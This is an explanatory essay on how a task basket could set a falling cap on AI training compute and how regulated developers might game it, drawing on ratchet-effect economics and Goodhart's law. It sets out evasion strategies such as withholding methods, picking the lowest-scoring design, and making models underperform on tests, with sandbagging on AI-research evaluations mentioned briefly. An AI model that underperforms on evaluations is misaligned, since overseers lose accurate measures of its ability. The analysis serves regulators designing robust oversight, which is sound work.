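# Gaming the task basket of an effective-compute index for AI training caps

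## How a task basket would set a cap on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several proposals for governing AI would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. Compute is also practical to regulate, because it depends on specialised chips that few companies make and an inspector can estimate it before a run starts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can yet predict with confidence, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

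A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. One remedy is to lower the cap in step with those gains. To measure them, the regulator needs a set of tests for judging whether an old model and a new one are equally capable. That set is the task basket, and the running estimate built on it is an effective-compute index. A developer that wants a looser cap would have a reason to prefer a low estimate of those gains. No regulator appears to run such an index, so the evidence on gaming one has to come from theory, from the ways researchers already measure AI models, and from other measures that governments have tied to rules, such as price statistics and pollution tests.

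### Effective compute

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. The difference is due to algorithmic efficiency, which in practice includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

Real efficiency, E, is the compute needed to reach a given capability with base-year methods, divided by the compute actually needed with current methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by E. If E is 10, a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches the same capability as a run of 10^25 FLOP would have in the base year.

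Suppose a regulator wants to hold effective compute at a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. The cap on actual compute then has to fall every year, and how far it falls depends on how fast efficiency grows:

| Growth in efficiency | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10× a year | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 60× a year | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

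The last figure is so small that a single H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago, could do that much arithmetic in about 26 hours at half its rated speed. Few people would expect 60× to hold for three years running, but the bottom row shows where the policy would stop working. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even at the slowest of these rates, in the top row, a cap that nobody revises is too loose by a factor of nine after two years.

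### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ so widely

The 3× and 60× in the table are the ends of the range that Barnett cites. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a wider survey published in 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho found estimates from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though Ho says this guess might change from one day to the next.

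Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. The familiar figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It estimates how quickly the compute others need to match a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis takes the models that reached that level with the least compute to date and fits a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57× a year, and the median gives 16×.

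The individual slopes ran from about 2× to nearly 30,000× a year, and a commenter on the forum LessWrong took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author conceded that nobody should trust the particular number, and gave 20× as an overall expectation, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The analysis seems to be decent evidence that catching up is faster than 3× a year, but it leaves the actual rate very uncertain.

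Followers can improve faster than the frontier because they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher"), a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. A regulator would have to decide whether such gains count towards E. Leaving them out would make E too low while developers under the cap can still use strong models from before the cap as teachers. If the cap works and no stronger teachers appear, gains from distillation should shrink.

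A second, more fundamental difficulty is that efficiency gains depend on the scale of training and on the starting point. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the changes helped a little, by the same factor at every scale, and together came to less than 10×. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, at reaching an undemanding level of performance and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Since training budgets were growing over the same period, some of what looks like steady invention may be a few old inventions producing larger gains at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can display exponential progress against one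 reference algorithm and none against another. A related experimental study, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, held data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6× a year.

E therefore varies with the amount of compute. An index that measures efficiency on the largest existing models and applies the result to a cap a hundred times lower could be badly wrong even if everyone involved were honest. It is safer to measure efficiency at amounts of compute close to the cap.

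The data are also thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, so few models can be compared over a long period. Researchers fill the gap with statistical shortcuts. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Models tuned to do well on benchmarks can also make progress look faster than it is. Even so, several approaches with different flaws produce estimates of "several times a year". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about 3× and 4×, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the cap must come down every year, but it would have to measure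 the size of the cut rather than take it from the literature.

### From a test score to a cap

The regulator first chooses a base year and a reference method, meaning one fixed recipe of model design, training algorithm and data. It trains models of several sizes with that recipe, tests each on the task basket, and plots the scores against compute. The resulting curve shows what score a given amount of compute would have produced in the base year, and how much base-year compute a given score would have required.

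A new model then takes the same tests and gets a score, s. The regulator finds s on the curve and reads off the compute that the reference method would have needed. Dividing that by the compute the new model actually used gives measured efficiency, M:

M = (compute the reference method needs to score s) ÷ (compute the new model used)

If K is the intended ceiling on effective compute, the cap follows:

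cap = K ÷ M

The cap depends on the reading from the curve, which assumes that two models with the same basket score are equally capable. This judgement is called capability equivalence. An inspector can check compute against chips and running time, but capability equivalence has to be inferred from tests. Whether a single scale can capture general ability at all is a separate and difficult question.

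Suppose the ceiling K is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains a new model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The reference method would have needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same basket score, so M is 4 and the regulator sets the cap at 10^25 ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But suppose the score is too low, and the model is really as capable as a reference model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Real efficiency is then 10, and an accurate score would have put the cap at 10^24 FLOP. A developer that trains right up to the actual cap gets 10 × 2.5 × 10^24 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, which is 2.5 times the ceiling.

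The same arithmetic holds for any ceiling. Real effective compute at the cap is E × K ÷ M, so it overshoots the ceiling by a factor of E/M, here 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. This ratio is called the understatement when it is above 1. If M is above E, the cap is tighter than intended.

Two choices remain after the regulator has settled on a basket. If new models score higher than any reference model did, someone has to extend the curve beyond the data or pay for larger reference runs. Someone also has to choose which value of M to use, because some developers are more efficient than others and their models will give different values. The cap is supposed to reflect what current methods can do, which argues for using the highest reliable value rather than an average.

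### The nearest existing basket

The closest thing to such an index today is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one capability scale using their scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index now gives 41 benchmarks. The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score is

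score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. Between an ECI of 140 and one of 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI, the steeper of the two, climbs from 25% to 72%, while on WeirdML it goes only from 39% to 59%.

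A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The benchmarks can be compared because some models have been tested on several of them. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported a move to a Bayesian version, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single figure. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to be included. Epoch AI explains that new data can slightly shift the values of models whose own results have not changed. Researchers can tolerate these shifts, but a regulator whose past caps depended on the values would probably have to freeze them.

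To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues needed a reference curve. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes, and fitted a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b reflects the quality of the method. The average k was 0.168, on the paper's own scale. With k held at that value for other models, b rose by 0.297 a year at the capability frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Following the models with the best methods for their date instead gave a central figure of 9. The result depends heavily on which model family serves as the reference. Llama 2 gives about 4× a year and Llama 3.1 about 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the capability-frontier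 estimate ranges from 1× to 50×.

A cap would also be sensitive to small changes in score. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a modest gap in capability corresponds to a large multiple of compute. In the earlier example, M was 4 when it should have been 10. With k at 0.168, that error requires a shortfall of 0.168 × ln(2.5), or about 0.15 units. The paper's estimates are 2.51 for OpenAI's o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5, a gap of 0.14, with the frontier advancing by about 0.55 units a year. A basket score that understated a new model's ability by a little over three months of progress would therefore be enough to let effective compute reach two and a half times the ceiling.

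Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can distort the ECI by optimising for particular benchmarks, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Epoch limits selective reporting by running some tests itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards. These precautions suit a situation in which all developers want high scores.

### What laws and draft treaties provide

Existing law goes no further than letting officials revise a threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend that figure in light of technical developments, such as algorithmic improvements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point to similar powers in two American texts: President Biden's Executive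 Order 14110, which required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and California's bill SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024. All three texts attach duties to a threshold, but none caps training or ties the threshold to a test score by formula.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four draft treaties that would prohibit training above caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended starting at 10^24 and noted that new algorithms regularly make systems more powerful at a given level of compute. They also wrote a treaty text under which governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think revisions may be needed as often as every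 couple of months.

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed procedure. A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, its director-general can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each member has a veto. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms to slow the growth of E, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list.

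One provision of the same draft comes close to a task basket. It calls for evaluating models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the technical body can follow trends in AI development and adjust the thresholds. The draft does not specify which tests to use or how far a given result should move the cap. Developers working under the cap would train these models, and the models' scores would help determine how much compute those developers could use next.

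## Why a regulated developer might want a low score

A training cap that falls as scores rise gives AI developers a reason to want low scores, although they normally want high ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 set of policy ideas, describes this worry for a related scheme. The US government would make AI companies spend most of their compute on serving customers and on openly published safety research, and would adjust the required shares as measured capabilities changed. Companies that wanted to move faster might then make their models underperform on purpose.

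For an effective-compute index, the argument has five premises:

1. The cap falls when measured efficiency, M, rises.
2. The cap binds, meaning that the developer would use more compute if it could.
3. The developer can lower its basket score without losing the abilities it values.
4. Lowering the score costs the developer less than the extra compute is worth.
5. The regulator cannot tell that the score is too low.

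The first premise is the rule cap = K ÷ M. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar link without a formula, in which regulators could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The paper would use tests only for this adjustment, not to trigger a pause directly, because no set of tests can cover every risk.

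How far a developer can lower one score while keeping the model's other abilities is a technical question. Whether the regulator would notice depends on its audits, and the AI Futures Project thinks it probably would. The remaining two premises, that the cap binds and that a low score is worth what the developer gives up for it, are economic questions.

### Whether the cap binds

A developer benefits from a looser cap only if it would use the extra compute. In existing laws, compute thresholds are only a first filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A low score under these laws would therefore save a developer some work and expense, but it would not allow the developer to train a larger model.

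The draft treaties would forbid training above their caps. Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the cap would immediately prevent developers from repeating that run. The loosest caps that Koopmanschap and Barten list are a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' cap.

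Even a generous cap probably binds before long if it falls with M. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about 4× a year, or about 1,000× in five years. If the cap also falls by a factor of 3 each year, the ratio of the compute developers want to the compute they may use grows 12× a year. A cap that starts 1,000 times above what developers want would then bind in less than three years.

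The cap might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, in which case M would stop rising and the pressure would ease. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) took a catalogue of past innovations and counted how many researchers could have developed within various compute limits. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though strict ones may slow it somewhat. Developers should therefore expect M to keep rising and the cap to fall after each measurement.

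### What a low score buys

Suppose that scores on the reference curve rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, gaining b points for every tenfold increase:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

To find the compute that the reference method needs for a score s, the regulator turns this round:

compute = 10^((s − a) ÷ b)

If the model scores d points lower, the reading shrinks by a factor of 10^(d/b). The compute the developer actually used has not changed, so M shrinks by the same factor and the cap grows by it. With b = 10, scoring three points lower gives a factor of 10^0.3, or almost exactly 2, so M halves and the cap doubles.

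| Points withheld (d) | Cap grows by, if b = 5 | If b = 10 | If b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 3 | 4× | 2× | 1.4× |
| 5 | 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 10 | 100× | 10× | 3.2× |

A low score reduces the compute estimate most where the curve is flat, because a small change in score there corresponds to a large change in compute. Tests that nearly every model fails or nearly every model passes are therefore poor choices for the basket, even if every developer is honest.

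The developer wants compute only as a means to ability. If current methods also gain b points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer that trains up to the looser cap gets a model exactly d points better than the ceiling was meant to allow, which is one point of real ability for each point withheld on the test. To keep the advantage, the developer has to withhold d points on the new model too, or M jumps back up and the cap comes down. If the developer withholds them, the new model's measured score lands exactly on the ceiling, and the cap appears to be working.

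Small errors also compound if they recur. Suppose real efficiency grows by 3× a year and the regulator measures 2.5×. The cap is too loose by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.44 after two, 1.73 after three and 2.07 after four, when E is 81 and M is 39. With b = 10, the shortfall in the score would have to grow by about 0.8 points a year to produce this error. An error of that size would be hard to spot from outside because estimates of the true growth rate differ so widely.

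### Holding back now for an easier target later

Economists found the same problem in planned economies and called it the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, noted that planners almost everywhere use current performance to help set future targets. An enterprise must therefore weigh the reward for a good year against the harder targets that follow. Weitzman modelled this as a choice over many periods, with a known rule for setting targets from results.

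Suppose an enterprise earns $1 for each unit it produces above its target, and every year the planner moves the target halfway towards the latest result. One extra unit earns $1 now, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. If the enterprise discounts future money at 10% a year, the higher targets cost it 83 cents. The extra unit is then worth only 17 cents, so the enterprise will not try very hard to produce it.

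In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole dropped the assumption that the planner follows a rule fixed in advance, because real planners can usually change the rule later. In their main model, the firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner watches it for one period and then designs a new scheme for the second. A productive firm earns more in the second period if the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less in the first. The planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal its productivity, but may have to use a first-period scheme that would be a mistake if there were no second period.

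Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, got a starker result by allowing a continuous range of efficiencies. Their regulator sees a firm's costs, but not its efficiency or how hard its manager works. They proved that no first-period scheme can make every type of firm reveal its efficiency. A firm that did so would make no profit in the second period, because the regulator would pay it only just enough to keep it from quitting. If it instead posed as a slightly less efficient firm, it would lose almost nothing in the first period and make a profit in the second. Laffont and Tirole also repeat an anecdote about garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

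In both of these models the authority pays the firm and wants to pay as little as possible, whereas a compute regulator only grants permission to train. But a compute cap shares the models' essential features. The developer knows its own efficiency better than the regulator does, the two deal with each other repeatedly, and what the regulator learns in one period sets the terms of the next.

Laffont and Tirole found that the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator can commit to not using what it learns, in which case it offers the same scheme twice. A regulator with an effective-compute index cannot make that commitment, because the index exists to set new caps based on the scores. The regulator could instead lower the cap by a fixed factor every year, whatever the scores. Developers would then gain nothing from doing badly, but the cap would no longer follow real efficiency.

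### Keeping efficient methods in reserve

A developer can respond to a ratchet without interfering with any test, by waiting to reveal a new training method. In *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, Carmichael and MacLeod describe workers on piece rates who keep good new ideas to themselves because firms cut the rate when workers start to earn too much. They compare their predictions with case histories from English cotton spinning in the nineteenth century.

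Suppose a developer whose models determine M finds a method that doubles efficiency. If it uses the method in a model that the regulator measures, M doubles and the cap halves. Effective compute stays at K, so the developer spends less on training but its best model gets no better. If it instead waits until the regulator has set the index, it can use the method under the old cap and get 2K of effective compute until the next measurement.

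An index that the regulator updates once a year is out of date most of the time. With real efficiency growing 3× a year, the factor by which the index understates it rises from 1 to 3 between measurements, even if every developer is honest. If developers submit only models built with year-old methods, the factor starts at 3 and reaches 9. They can do this without deliberately failing any test, because the models really are as good as the old methods can make them.

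Measuring more often shortens the time a developer can benefit from hiding a method. The list of approved techniques in the draft by Scher and colleagues would go further. It would apply to any run larger than 16 H100 chips can complete in about a week, so a developer would have to disclose a new method before using it in a run above that size. Without such a rule, the main deterrent to holding back a method is the risk to the developer itself. A rival may find the same method, or a researcher who knows it may leave, and in the meantime the developer spends more than it needs to on every model it trains.

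### Effort moves to what the basket leaves out

A low basket score may also come from an ordinary shift of effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who divide their attention between several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. In its example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results spends more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

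In their model, pay rises linearly with measured performance, and spending more time on one task makes the agent less willing to spend time on the others. They show that the principal should reward a measurable task less strongly if competing tasks are hard to measure. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus. If a task that nobody can measure is also essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an agent who does not mind risk, because any bonus on the measurable task would draw all effort away from the essential one.

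An effective-compute index gives a developer the opposite of a teacher's incentive to raise test scores, because each extra point on the basket reduces the compute the developer can use. Abilities outside the basket don't have this effect, so a developer would have reason to put its data, researchers and later training into them, and M would miss some of the resulting gains. The regulator would find it hard to object to any single decision like this, because developers routinely choose what their models should be good at.

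Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a principal would sometimes ideally put a negative bonus on a useful, measurable task to push the agent's attention towards something else. But if the agent can lower its measured performance without losing anything, the best bonus may be zero, even when the measurement is perfectly accurate, because a penalty on good results would only produce bad results. By this reasoning, an index can work only to the extent that developers lose something they care about when they score low.

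### Customers, investors and rivals

A low score can lose a developer customers and investment, because buyers compare models before choosing one and investors want evidence that a company is keeping up. In an earlier model by Holmström, an agent in a competitive market where pay depends on past results tries to prove its efficiency. Laffont and Tirole contrast this agent with the firm in their own model, which may try to show that it is inefficient. AI developers under a cap would be judged by both the market and the regulator.

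Whether a developer gains from a low score depends on whether the regulator and customers see the same abilities. Suppose a developer hides its model's real ability from the regulator by offering customers a weaker version. The looser cap lets it train a better model, but selling that model at full strength would reveal its ability and lead the regulator to tighten the cap. The developer therefore loses sales by offering the weaker version and gains ability that it cannot use in the market.

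Holding back makes more sense if the ability lies outside the basket, or if customers can see performance that the regulator does not measure. It also makes sense if the developer never meant to sell the model, since a company may value a strong model mainly for its own research, and no customer would see the disappointing score. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to see evaluations of internal models and worries about underperformance on tests of AI research, and these are probably the cases where commercial pressure to score well is weakest.

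Laboratory evidence suggests that competition can be a strong remedy for hiding ability in the right setting. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010), some players acted as workers and others as firms. A talented worker who produced 100 units in the first stage instead of 50 revealed that talent, and the firm could then charge a higher fee in the second stage. Many talented workers held back when they had to stay with the same firm. This behaviour nearly disappeared when players could change partners, whether there was a surplus of firms or of workers.

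Workers in that experiment could leave the firm that had learned how productive they were. An AI developer can look for new customers, but it cannot change its regulator without moving abroad, and an international cap would remove even that option. Competition also doesn't help in every model of the ratchet. Carmichael and MacLeod conclude that piece-rate workers will inevitably hold back under competition, and that firms can win their cooperation only in some non-competitive situations. The better argument for optimism is that customers reward good models, but this applies only to what customers see.

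Competition can also make a developer want a *tighter* rule. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that sets a pollution standard, sees how far firms have cut the cost of meeting it, and then revises the standard for everyone. A monopolist facing this regulator does not innovate, but if the regulator commits to a standard in advance, the monopolist's innovation is 0.12 on the model's scale. With two competing firms, the figures are 0.08 without commitment and 0.10 with it, a much smaller difference than for the monopolist. If one firm holds back, the other can innovate, bring on a stricter standard and raise its rival's costs. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger regulation.

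These figures come from one set of assumptions about costs and demand, and Puller warns that the results are sensitive to them. They also depend on the innovator keeping its advantage. When 40% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80% to zero. AI methods spread through publications, departing staff and distillation, so the protection Puller found for competing firms may be weak in AI.

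A compute cap also differs from a pollution standard in how it affects rivals. If all developers train up to the cap, halving it takes the same number of points from each of them, at least on the simple curve above, so the more efficient developer's lead stays the same. Developers with little compute have the most to gain from a tight cap. A company that can afford only 10^23 FLOP loses nothing if the cap drops from 10^24 to 10^23, while its richer rivals lose a factor of ten in compute. Such a company would want to score well, and a regulator would benefit from including it in the measurements.

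### One cap for many developers

A developer that scores low under a common cap shares the benefit with its competitors but bears the drawbacks alone. It would keep the whole benefit if each developer had its own cap, based on its own scores.

Suppose the regulator measures ten developers, takes the logarithm of each one's efficiency and averages the ten with equal weight. One developer then halves its measured efficiency by scoring three points lower, again with b = 10. M falls by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%, and the cap rises by about 7% for everyone. The higher cap is worth 0.3 points of real ability to each developer, including the nine that didn't lower their scores, so each would prefer that the others underperform.

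The protection weakens as the number of developers falls. The AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies in one of its calculations. With three companies, halving one figure raises the cap by 26%, which is worth a full point.

If the index instead takes the highest reliable value of M, low scores from most developers have no effect. Only the leader can lower the index, and only to the runner-up's value. If the leader's M is 10 and the runner-up's is 8, the leader can raise the cap by at most 25%. If the runner-up's is 4, the leader can raise the cap to 2.5 times its level without anyone's help. The rule works well in a close race but badly when one developer is far ahead, which is also when a mistake about that developer's models would be most dangerous.

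Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, tested whether sharing the benefit discourages people from holding back. They paid students 20 cents for each fundraising letter they put into an envelope, over two ten-minute periods. Students who faced no threat of a pay cut averaged 34.6 letters in the first period. Other students knew beforehand that if they individually completed more than 29 letters in the first period, their rate would drop to 10 cents in the second. These students held back significantly.

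Cardella and Depew then put students in groups of seven and cut everyone's rate only if at least four of the seven went over 29. Students now held back very little, apparently because each hoped that the others would hold back instead. In a final version, each group had three minutes to talk in private before starting work, and students restricted their output again.

The experiment used small stakes and a threshold that everyone knew, and an AI company's decisions are far more complicated than stuffing envelopes. But it tests the right mechanism, and it suggests that a common cap gives real protection only as long as developers do not coordinate. Workers who restricted their output in the first period were also less productive later, probably because they had less practice. This could matter for AI, because a developer that leaves a new method unused for a year also gives up a year of learning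 how to use it.

### When developers act together

If all ten developers in the example halve their figures, M halves, the cap doubles and each developer gets back the full three points of real ability. Such an agreement would be easier to reach among a few companies with similar interests, and easier to keep if each could check the others' scores. They would also need some way to punish a member that broke the agreement to win customers with a better model. Developers already have legitimate occasions to discuss measurement. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators follow the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how to count training compute. A regulator could reasonably accept such technical help and still keep developers out of decisions about the basket.

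A government could restore the incentive without any agreement between companies by ordering its national developers to hold back, compensating them for lost sales and keeping their best models for its own use. Under an international cap, a state that directs half of the developers in an equally weighted average could halve their figures and raise the cap by 41%. The rival state would get the same increase, so this would appeal mainly to a government that cared more about having more capable systems than about its relative position.

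Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto any lasting cut in the cap, so neither would need low test scores to prevent one. A state would have more reason to arrange low scores if it had no veto and the cap were set automatically from M.

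## Goodhart's law and what counts as gaming a basket

A basket score can drift away from real ability even if nobody plans it. Economists described the general problem long before anyone proposed an effective-compute index, and Charles Goodhart, a British economist, gave it its best-known form at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to fight inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far followed incomes most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. This was a throwaway remark based on limited observation,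 with no deeper theory behind it.

Goodhart's law concerns relationships that are real but depend heavily on the institutions of the time, as Steele explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999). The link between benchmark scores and general ability is probably such a relationship. Researchers have observed it among models whose developers wanted high scores, but developers would no longer want them under a cap that falls as scores rise.

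In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the American social scientist Donald Campbell (1979) argued more broadly that heavier use of a statistic in government decisions increases the pressure to corrupt it and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one school programme, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to particular questions. Campbell also mentions rumours that some programmes gave the first test in a way designed to produce low scores, so that later gains would look larger.

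Campbell also gives the example of Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the voting figures, although officials guarded the vote count far more carefully. He thought this trust was justified because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. By the same reasoning, a benchmark's good record in research is weak evidence that it would stay reliable once a cap depended on it.

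The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *Improving ratings* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. Strathern adapted it from Keith Hoskin's 1996 writing on accountability. It is easier to remember than Goodhart's version, but it is a stronger claim because it implies that the measure fails outright. A regulator using an index would need to know how far measured efficiency, M, falls below real efficiency, E, and why.

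### Four ways a score can come apart from ability

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Most of its examples involve pressure to raise a measure, but the same logic applies to pressure to lower one.

Regressional Goodhart arises because every imperfect measure contains error. If a score is ability plus noise, selecting an extreme score also tends to select extreme noise. A developer that builds several versions of a model and submits the one with the lowest basket score will therefore tend to submit one that the basket underrates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the four effects and unavoidable with any measure.

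Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to unusual cases in which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. In AI, models that recalled more facts without help have generally been more useful, so a closed-book exam could serve as a rough test of usefulness. But a developer searching for useful models with low scores might end up with a small model that looks everything up instead of recalling it. A regulator that had fitted its curve of usefulness against exam scores to older kinds of model would underestimate how useful this one is.

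In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. An AI regulator might order developers to remove hazardous chemistry from their training data while the basket still contains chemistry questions. Scores would fall, and so would M, even though training methods were as efficient as before and developers had only obeyed the rules.

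Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" in this category. The cobra effect is named after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their simple model of the cobra effect, an incentive adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goal. The rule cap = K ÷ M subtracts it instead, so a developer that used to want only good models now also wants low scores. It might hold back a model's ability during the test, or train the model to be weak at the kinds of task in the basket. It could also exploit one of the other Goodhart mechanisms, of which the regressional one needs the least effort.

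### Choosing the lowest of twenty scores

Suppose a developer trains 20 designs with the same compute each, and all have equal real ability. Their basket scores still vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points, because each design happens to suit some tasks better than others. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.74 points, below the mean. On the reference curve from the earlier examples, where ten points correspond to a tenfold change in compute (b = 10), submitting that design understates efficiency by a factor of 10^0.374, or about 2.4. The cap is then about 2.4 times too high, even though the developer has not weakened any model.

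| Designs tried | Expected lowest score, in points below average | Understatement at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3× |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.7× |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.4× |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.2× |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 4.4× |

A developer gets much of the benefit from the first few designs, because the gain grows very slowly as more are tried. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the approximation that the gain from picking the most extreme of N candidates grows with √(2 ln N). The spread of the scores matters more than the number of designs. If the standard deviation were 1 point, 20 designs would give an understatement of only 1.5 points.

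Real designs would also differ in ability, so a developer that picks the lowest-scoring design may give up some real performance. *Photons = Tokens* models the share of a score difference that reflects ability as ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and ability. If ρ is 0.5, a design that scores 3.7 points below the mean is on average only about 0.9 points worse in ability.

Training 20 full-size models would be expensive. A developer could instead make 20 variants of one model in the later stages of training, which usually cost much less, but the variants might differ less from one another.

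The regulator's remedy depends on why the scores vary. If the 2-point spread comes from chance in testing, the regulator can retest the chosen design and expect an average score. If the design is consistently worse at the basket's tasks and better at others, it will score low every time, and the regulator would need a broader basket.

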